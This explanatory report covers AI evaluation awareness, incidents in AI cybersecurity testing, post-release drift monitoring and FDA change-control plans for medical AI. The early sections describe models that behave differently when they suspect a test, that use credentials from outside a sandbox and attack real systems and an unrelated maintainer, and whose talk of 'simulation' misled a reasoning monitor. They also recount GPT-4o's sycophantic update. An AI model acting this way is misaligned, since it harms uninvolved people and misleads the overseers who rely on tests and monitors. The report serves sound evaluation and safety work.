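Neither way of measuring evaluation awareness is very satisfactory. Reading a model's reasoning misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested may itself suggest the idea. A high rate of correct identification also means little unless the tester knows how often the model mistakes real use for a test, since a model that always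 answers "test" will identify every test correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models have described their surroundings as simulated even in real use.

#### What awareness implies about use

Awareness of being tested changes behaviour in at least some models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may therefore behave better in the test than in use.

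Anthropic found that models seemed more willing to take harmful actions once they had concluded they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this belief simulation awareness. They measure it separately from evaluation awareness because simulation awareness can make the rate of harmful actions in a test too high, while evaluation awareness can make it too low. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted the worst kind of attack in 32% of their scenarios, but in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so these results don't show what it would do with a real connection.

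If a model suspects in most runs that it is being tested, the results give very little evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 runs and voices suspicion in 96 of them. The other four runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% when the model is unsuspecting. With 1,000 runs, 40 of them without voiced suspicion, the upper bound is still about 7%. Both bounds are optimistic, because the model may have had suspicions in the remaining runs without writing them down.

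Anthropic's November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. As Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain their actions. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 36-point fall could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

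A model that notices it is being tested may still do exactly what it would have done anyway, so awareness alone doesn't show that it is hiding something. Testers can find out by running the same tasks with more and less obvious clues that they are tests and comparing the results. For a narrow product, the check can be simpler. The clinics could feed old, labelled messages into the assistant's live queue in the same format as new ones, keep them out of the nurses' lists, and see whether the miss rate matches the one in the maker's test.

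### Incidents that pre-release tests did not foresee

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and in September it published a reassessment. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in an exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's released products.

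Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind in September and now thinks the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have inferred what they believed from what they wrote.

The strongest evidence for this comes from replays of the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model partway through the record and edited the information it saw. When given clearer signs that its environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence alone, without the preceding hours of work, were much more likely to conclude from it that the system was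 real.

Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In Wiesbrock's terms, that class of cases was empty, so no reweighting of the existing results could have revealed the problem.

One of the audits did contain a faint sign. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed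 to the model's conduct. A difference too small to distinguish from noise on the tested cases may be much larger on other cases.

The incident also exposed a weakness in checking models by reading their reasoning. Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors over the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

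### Two readings of the replays

UK AISI also had an incident during cybersecurity testing, in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

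Anthropic and UK AISI both analysed the incident and published their findings on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record up to just before the attack and summarised it, as agents on long tasks routinely do. They then edited the summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let models continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the outside world.

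Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. When they gave the model the same information and questioned it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A tester who had only asked for its judgement would have passed it. Most of the other models they tried showed the same gap between answers and actions.

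To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 new simulated scenarios. Anthropic had built a similar exercise for its September assessment. Both found that models released after Mythos 5 did much better:

| Model | Attempted the final stage of an attack (UK AISI) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
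| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The columns differ so much partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that adapts its scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and warns that its rates are therefore probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Neither column shows how often these models will misbehave in use, because nobody knows how often the tested conditions arise there.

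XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two bodies disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic had presented evidence for the training explanation in September. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a wider range of alignment exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. This is better evidence than a trend across models because both models came from the same half-trained version. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, and the extra training may also have made the model quicker to recognise a simulation.

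Järviniemi and colleagues don't rule out better training, but they say they can't confidently credit it because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as an alignment test. Opus 5.5 never went through with an attack, either in the replays or in the 100 scenarios, and the researchers suspect that this awareness is part of the reason.

The published evidence fits both explanations, and someone deciding whether to rely on one of these models should probably act on the Institute's more cautious reading. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models too. In its own exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly describing the environment as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such actions as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 had also described a real person as simulated.

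Another weakness of replays is that the result depends heavily on the record the tester picks. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the decisive point in the Mythos 5 incident, it declined to proceed every time. At the corresponding point in another incident, it went ahead almost every time. In each case Opus 5 was given a long history of another model's actions and took only one turn, so neither result shows what it would have done from the start.

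### Why wider permissions need new evidence

The models in these incidents had permissions that ordinary users' products lack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its tools, access and safeguards. Anthropic calculated that the filter in one of its coding products, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in one incident, 55% of Opus 4.7's in another, and only 7% of an internal research model's in a third.

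A model may also behave well in a test only because it couldn't do otherwise. In the UK AISI scenarios, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attempted the final stage of an attack. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models like GPT-5.5 could attempt attacks more often where doing so is easier. Both models scored zero, but an operator who gives them more access has much less reason to expect GPT-5.5's score to stay at zero.

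Tightening a test environment makes it harder to study whether behaviour under test carries over to use. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes real-time monitoring and stricter controls on internet access, which the Institute put in place before resuming most of its testing. These precautions are sensible, but a model in a closed environment has less opportunity to do harm and perhaps more clues that it is being tested.

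Suppose the maker of the message assistant has good evidence that the assistant misses no more than 1% of emergencies, and now offers an update that lets it close messages it classifies as harmless. The model is the same, and the miss rate may be too. But a nurse used to read missed emergencies by the next working day, and now nobody will, so a rate that the clinics could accept before may be far too high. The update also makes new errors possible, such as closing a message because it contains an instruction to do so, and the old test had no cases for those.

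Some of these errors may appear only once people are using the product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of that model, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. It recommends releasing such systems in stages, with a new authorisation at each stage. The clinics could begin by letting the assistant propose closures for a nurse to approve, and count how many the nurse rejects.

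## Drift: how performance changes after release and how it is detected

If the clinics count how many proposed closures a nurse rejects in the first month, they learn how the assistant behaved that month. The fifth premise of the argument from test to use covers the time after that, and it holds if the product and its surroundings stay the same or if someone catches the changes. Engineers call a change in performance after release "drift", and it can happen even when nobody modifies the product.

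### What can change

| What changes | Example at the clinics |
|---|---|
| The incoming cases | A new clinic joins, and half its patients write in Spanish |
| The right answer for a case | After a drug warning, "bruising since I started the new tablets" becomes an emergency |
| The model | The company that supplies the language model replaces it under the same name |
| The systems that run it | The text-message gateway starts cutting off long messages |
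| The measuring instrument | An updated automated judge approves more misses, or the test's answer key goes out of date |

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, a change in the incoming data, from concept drift, a change in how the data relate to the right answer. New laboratory instruments at a hospital may cause dataset drift, and a revised treatment guideline may cause concept drift.

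Model changes are a particular problem for product makers who rent a model from another company. Programmers normally choose when to adopt a new version of a software component, and can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a company hosting a language model can change the weights, safety policies or servers while customers keep using the same address.

A change in the tool that measures a product is easy to mistake for a change in the product itself. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that when GPT-4 judged patients' outcomes in a clinical trial, its agreement, sensitivity and specificity differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. Anyone using GPT-4 to monitor another product over those months could have seen that product's score move even if the product had not changed.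 A maker can guard against this by keeping a set of answers that physicians have marked and having the judging model mark them again after every update.

### Running the same cases again

The simplest check uses a fixed set of cases, for example 500 old emergencies that physicians have labelled.

1. Before release, the maker runs the set several times and records every answer. This shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
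2. Each week, and after any announced update, the maker runs the set again through the same systems that handle patients' messages.
3. It compares the answers case by case as well as in total.
4. If more answers have changed than the earlier runs would explain, someone reads the changed cases and decides whether to go back to the old version.

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases after release catches most changes to the model and some faults in the systems around it. It can't catch a change in the incoming cases, because the set contains none of the new ones. If the right answer to a case changes, the check is misleading because it still marks the old answer as correct. It can also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests.

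A much cheaper check can run every hour. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes sending the single letter "x", requesting one token back and recording these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. In tests on five small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test.

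An alarm from this method doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, so the maker would still have to run the 500 emergencies. The method also works only where the service returns the probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, 23% of the services that responded returned them.

#### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, one test used a poorly designed set of 500 numbers and asked whether each was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

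The study that reported a decline in GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers tested it on 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability.

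Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. In the revised paper, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which still called almost every number composite. The March version did better than one would expect from the criticism, probably because the new composites were easier. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, including even numbers.

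The programming result also depended on how the answers were scored. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as given and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With this extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. Chen and colleagues compared two separately dated versions, although *Test Before You Deploy* cites the fall to 10% as drift "without any version change".

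A change in the model's behaviour could cause failures at the clinics even if its capability stayed the same. If their software looks for the word "FLAG" and an updated model starts writing "Flag:", the software could miss every emergency even though the model still recognises them as well as before.

The study also shows why a maker should compare answers one by one. On American medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers may therefore have gone from right to wrong. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation. On a set of opinion questions, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed 2.8% of the time, and two runs of the June version disagreed 7.0% of the time.

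By the time the paper's test results were published, many users had been convinced for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took the paper as confirmation, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Comparing the incoming cases

A maker can look for changes in incoming messages without knowing which ones are emergencies. It records features such as language, length, sender and time of day during a reference period, then measures the same features each week. A statistical test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The maker can also track the share of messages the assistant flags alongside these features.

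*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, checks for drift in 17 radiology algorithms that it built. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. An alert goes out when a scanner model appears for the first time or a measurement falls outside its previous range.

Two of the failures showed up in the most basic figure, the number of runs per week. Runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. Runs of a prostate algorithm fell to zero after a change in the technical architecture. Accuracy tests would not have caught either fault, because the algorithms still worked on any scan that reached them. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results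 from radiologists who were waiting for them.

Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing after the clinic bought a new type of CT scanner. The crashes looked like separate problems until an annual review traced them to the large images and thin slices common on the new scanners. Without the algorithm, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

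If the maker already knows the failure rate for each class of message, it can make an early estimate of how much a change in the mix will raise the overall failure rate. In the earlier example, where the assistant did badly on relatives' messages, the overall miss rate would rise from about 2.4% to 4.4% if those messages went from 5% to 10% of emergencies.

Comparing inputs misses any change that doesn't alter the messages, such as a new model, a new guideline or a faulty judge. It also flags harmless changes. With 125,000 messages a week, a rise in the Spanish share from 10.0% to 10.4% would be statistically significant but probably unimportant. Even a real change in the inputs may not harm performance. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that some breast cancer models worked well with new ultrasound software while others did not.

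### Counting confirmed failures

The most direct way to detect drift is to count failures. A control chart plots the count week by week against a limit and raises an alarm when the count reaches it.

Suppose the maker supplies clinics that together receive 10,000 emergencies a week. Physicians check a random 200 of them. The assistant normally misses 1%, so they find two misses in an average week, and the maker sets the alarm at six. If *p* is the true miss rate, the chance of an alarm in any week is

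$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{200}{k}p^k(1-p)^{200-k}$$

At a miss rate of 1%, the weekly chance of an alarm is 0.016, so a false alarm sounds about once in 60 weeks. If the miss rate doubles to 2%, the chance rises only to 0.213, and the alarm takes an average of 1/0.213, or nearly five, weeks to sound. By then the assistant has missed over 450 additional emergencies, at 100 a week.

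| Alarm at | False alarm about once in | Average wait after the rate doubles | Additional misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 misses | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 270 |
| 6 misses | 62 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 470 |
| 7 misses | 233 weeks | 9.2 weeks | 920 |

A cumulative-sum chart, which carries over results from earlier weeks, does somewhat better. Each week, the maker might add the new misses to a running total, subtract three, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. With an alarm at a total of four, false alarms come about once in 88 weeks and the average wait after a doubling is 4.2 weeks. Checking more cases helps far more. With 1,000 checked emergencies a week and an alarm at 18 misses, the wait falls to about a week and a half, with no more false alarms than before.

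The group of clinics from the earlier sections, with 80 emergencies a week, can't do that. Even if physicians reread every message and the alarm sounds at four misses, a doubling of the miss rate takes about 13 weeks to detect. Only about ten additional patients would be affected, but the clinics would rely on a much worse assistant for those three months.

A confirmed-failure chart can detect any of the changes in the table at the start of this section, as long as the physicians who check the answers keep up with current guidelines. But it detects them late and may miss small or brief ones. A sharp rise in failures in one small group of patients may also not be visible in the overall count.

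### Late, missing and altered outcomes

To find 200 emergencies, physicians have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen messages, because about 8% of messages describe an emergency. They can't take the emergencies from the flagged messages, because those don't include emergencies the product missed.

Waiting for actual outcomes is cheaper but slower. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the usual delays before outcomes were known for four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks. In the paper's worked example, each week of delay adds another 100 missed emergencies.

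Drift sometimes goes undetected. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals can no longer find mistakes by comparing the software's readings with a radiologist's. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal, and warns that relying on incident reports is probably not enough. The clinics would need the same kind of random check if they let the assistant close messages by itself.

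A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an algorithm marks 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 40 of them would do so without further care. The hospital gives them all a follow-up appointment, which halves the risk, and 20 return. The algorithm's apparent success rate falls from 40% to 20%, although its predictions are as good as before. If the hospital switched it off in response, 20 more patients would return. If staff kept using the algorithm but stopped acting on its predictions, its apparent success rate would rise back to 40%.

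*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions. A hospital can compare patients who received the same care, adjusting for how clinicians chose whom to treat, but this works only if clinicians sometimes leave similar patients untreated. Randomly assigning follow-up appointments avoids this dependence on clinicians' choices, but some patients then miss an appointment that might have helped them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside a batch of cases at regular intervals to test whether acting on the predictions changes outcomes.

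This difficulty mostly does not apply to the message assistant if physicians judge each message by its text, as they did in the Medicaid study. It would apply fully if the maker counted only patients who were hospitalized, because a nurse who responds quickly to a flagged message may prevent the admission.

### Staged release and a rule for stopping

When the maker itself changes the product, it can limit the harm by releasing the new version gradually.

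1. Before starting, the maker writes down what it will measure, which result will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.
2. The new version handles a small random share of messages, and the old version handles the rest.
3. Physicians check cases from both versions in the same weeks, so a change in the patients affects both.
4. If the new version reaches the failure limit, all messages go back to the old one.
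5. If it doesn't, its share grows once physicians have checked a set number of cases.

Suppose the new version misses 2% of emergencies instead of 1%. If it handles 2% of the messages, it receives about 200 emergencies a week. With the same alarm at six, detection still takes nearly five weeks on average, but the extra misses before detection fall from about 470 to about nine.

However, the worse version has a 38% chance of getting through a four-week trial without an alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a 13-week trial, in which a version as good as the old one has a 19% chance of being stopped by a false alarm.

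If an assistant only flags messages, a new version can also be introduced more safely. It first runs in the background on every message while the old version's flags stay in use. Physicians then read only the messages that one version flagged and the other didn't. This comparison shows which version is better, but it doesn't reveal the messages that both miss.

Staged release does not protect against changes that come later from patients, guidelines or suppliers. It can also miss a fault in the update itself if the trial measures the wrong thing or the fault is too rare to show up among the first users.

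#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that failed because of what its pre-release trial measured. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, including most of those on behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release it.

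The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports that the model had become too agreeable.

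OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so the model had been trained to do well on a measure meant to check it. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when the quantitative results are good.

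#### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran Claude. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread the load between servers.

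Two more faults began in late August. One, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. Its effects depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

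Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released the changes to small groups first. The evaluations didn't detect the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints, which began in early August. It couldn't at first tell these from the complaints it normally receives, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

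The first fault could stay hidden in an average score. If a request sent to the wrong server had a 50% chance of a good answer instead of 90%, the average would fall by 0.3 points with 0.8% of requests affected, far less than the 2.6-point margin of error of a 500-case test. With 16% affected, it would fall by 6.4 points. Some users had much worse results than average because the system tended to send their later requests to the same wrong server. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

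The clinics couldn't rely on complaints to detect problems, because a nurse can't see a missed emergency the way Claude or ChatGPT users can see a bad answer.

### How much released products have drifted

Evidence from products in use is still sparse. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, audits and incident reports. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA asked the public in 2025 which monitoring methods already worked at scale.

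Kopanitsa's study, one of the more detailed, follows four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months and covers between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions from each. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time. The table compares results before release with those from the sixth month onward.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
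|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predicted risks are too extreme. For the intensive-care and sepsis systems, the slope dropped to 0.88 and 0.86 respectively in the first six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the loss of calibration late. Missing and delayed input data were more closely associated with this loss than changes in patients' demographics were.

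Kopanitsa kept the systems anonymous, and all of them come from one organisation, so it is hard to know how typical they are. Treatment may also explain part of the decline. The intensive-care and sepsis systems both prompt staff to act, and successful treatment of high-risk patients would make good predictions look too extreme.

Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this figure does not estimate how many medical tools will get worse, and treats decline over time as a risk rather than a certainty.

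Studies of language models over days or weeks have mostly found stable performance. In *AI in respiratory care*, six models answered questions about a lung-disease guideline for seven days, and their accuracy showed no trend. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on 16 models, most of them daily, from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores moved slightly from day to day, but no model steadily improved or declined.

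Cummins-Mburu and colleagues stress that performance changed enough to alter the models' ranking. But the two leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%, so ordinary variation between runs could easily make them swap places. The researchers' trial run in July may have detected a real decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, shortly before OpenAI announced that it had modified the model.

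Over longer periods, the results are mixed. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, GPT-4 improved from 88.0% in June 2023 to 93.7% in December 2024 on multiple-choice questions for British doctors. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* followed ChatGPT for 180 days. Its score on 51 yes-or-no questions rose from 47 to 50, but its multiple-choice results ended lower than they started. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, three chatbots changed their answers to between four and seven of 12 cases from April 2024 to March 2025, some for the better and some for the worse. Because these studies used so few questions, they are better evidence that answers change than that quality is rising or falling.

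Companies that rent out models often offer fixed versions, which should prevent such changes. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 of these services from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, an average of one per service every 14 months, and none on OpenAI's 19. They set a high threshold, so they may have missed smaller changes, and they couldn't tell whether a change came from a new model or new server software.

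Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. A maker that rents a model for the message assistant should therefore get a contract that promises advance notice of changes, and run its own checks.

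## Approving a medical device whose AI will change

When a product drifts, its maker usually wants to retrain it. For a medical device in the United States, that may require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. This works for a device like a hospital bed, but a maker of AI software may want to retrain its product every few months, and patients keep using the old version while the FDA reviews each new one.

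The FDA can approve a device together with a plan for changing it. The maker describes in advance what it will change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. The agency proposed this approach in 2019. The law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020. Congress wrote the approach into law in December 2022.

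A device can reach the American market by three main routes. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The de novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires clinical evidence.

The message assistant would probably count as a device. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, but only if they can review the basis for its advice themselves, and a nurse who never opens an unflagged message can't do that.

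### What the maker submits

In January 2025 the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering the product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists what the agency wants in an application: a risk assessment, a description of the data and the model, test results, the user interface and labelling, and arrangements for cybersecurity and for monitoring performance after release.

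FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a related document, gives the agency's fullest definition of test data. The test data must never have been used to train the model. They should represent the patients and places the device is for, and should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. A maker who trained the assistant on messages from clinics in Ohio would therefore test it on messages from elsewhere. The Michigan doctors discovered the weakness of Epic's sepsis alarm by testing it at another site.

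FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) reports that, under the draft, validation should also account for equipment, device configurations and, where relevant, the user's skill. When "feasible and appropriate", it should measure repeatability and reproducibility, meaning how much results vary under the same conditions and under different ones.

If the message assistant missed three of 1,000 test emergencies, its measured miss rate was 0.3%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.8%. The maker would also need to run the same messages several times to find out whether the assistant always misses the same three. If the application gave only the 0.3%, the reviewer couldn't judge how high the true rate might be or whether the misses vary between runs.

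The January 2025 guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. For fiscal 2026, the FDA had put it on the "B-list", which the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as documents to publish if resources permit. On 1 October 2026, the agency made finishing it one of its top priorities for the next twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even final guidance would not be binding. The word "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, and a maker may try to show safety and effectiveness in another way.

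### The change control plan

A predetermined change control plan sets out the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device and how it will assess them. It covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Manufacturers can already make smaller changes by recording them in their own quality system. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the new version, covers all three routes to market.

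The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes. According to FDA Law Blog (2025), the agency wants a "limited number" of specific changes. The modification protocol explains step by step how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and includes pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it should do this for each change separately and for all of them together, and should cover bias.

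For the message assistant, a plan to retrain might look like this:

| Part | What the maker might propose |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the classifier every three months on newly labelled messages. The kinds of input, the output and the intended use stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on 1,000 new emergencies. Release it only if it misses at most four, does no worse than the old version on relatives' messages, and stays within a fixed limit on false alarms. |
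| Impact assessment | Retraining should reduce misses on relatives' messages but may increase them elsewhere. Each version first runs in the background for two weeks, and the old one stays available. |

The limit is four misses because the clinics require that at most 1% of emergencies be missed. Four misses in 1,000 emergencies give an upper bound of 0.91% on the miss rate, and five give 1.05%. A version whose true miss rate is 2 in 1,000 will pass about 95% of the time.

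If a retrained version passes, the maker can release it without a new submission. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan must describe the change, and the maker must carry it out as described. If the new version misses five, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker also can't raise the limit to five, because most changes to the plan need a new submission.

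The update that lets the assistant close harmless messages falls outside the plan. Deciding that nobody needs to read a message is a different intended use from flagging it for a nurse, and a plan can't authorise a change of intended use, however well the assistant does on the 1,000 emergencies. The maker would need a new submission, with evidence about wrongly closed messages.

#### Weak points in a plan

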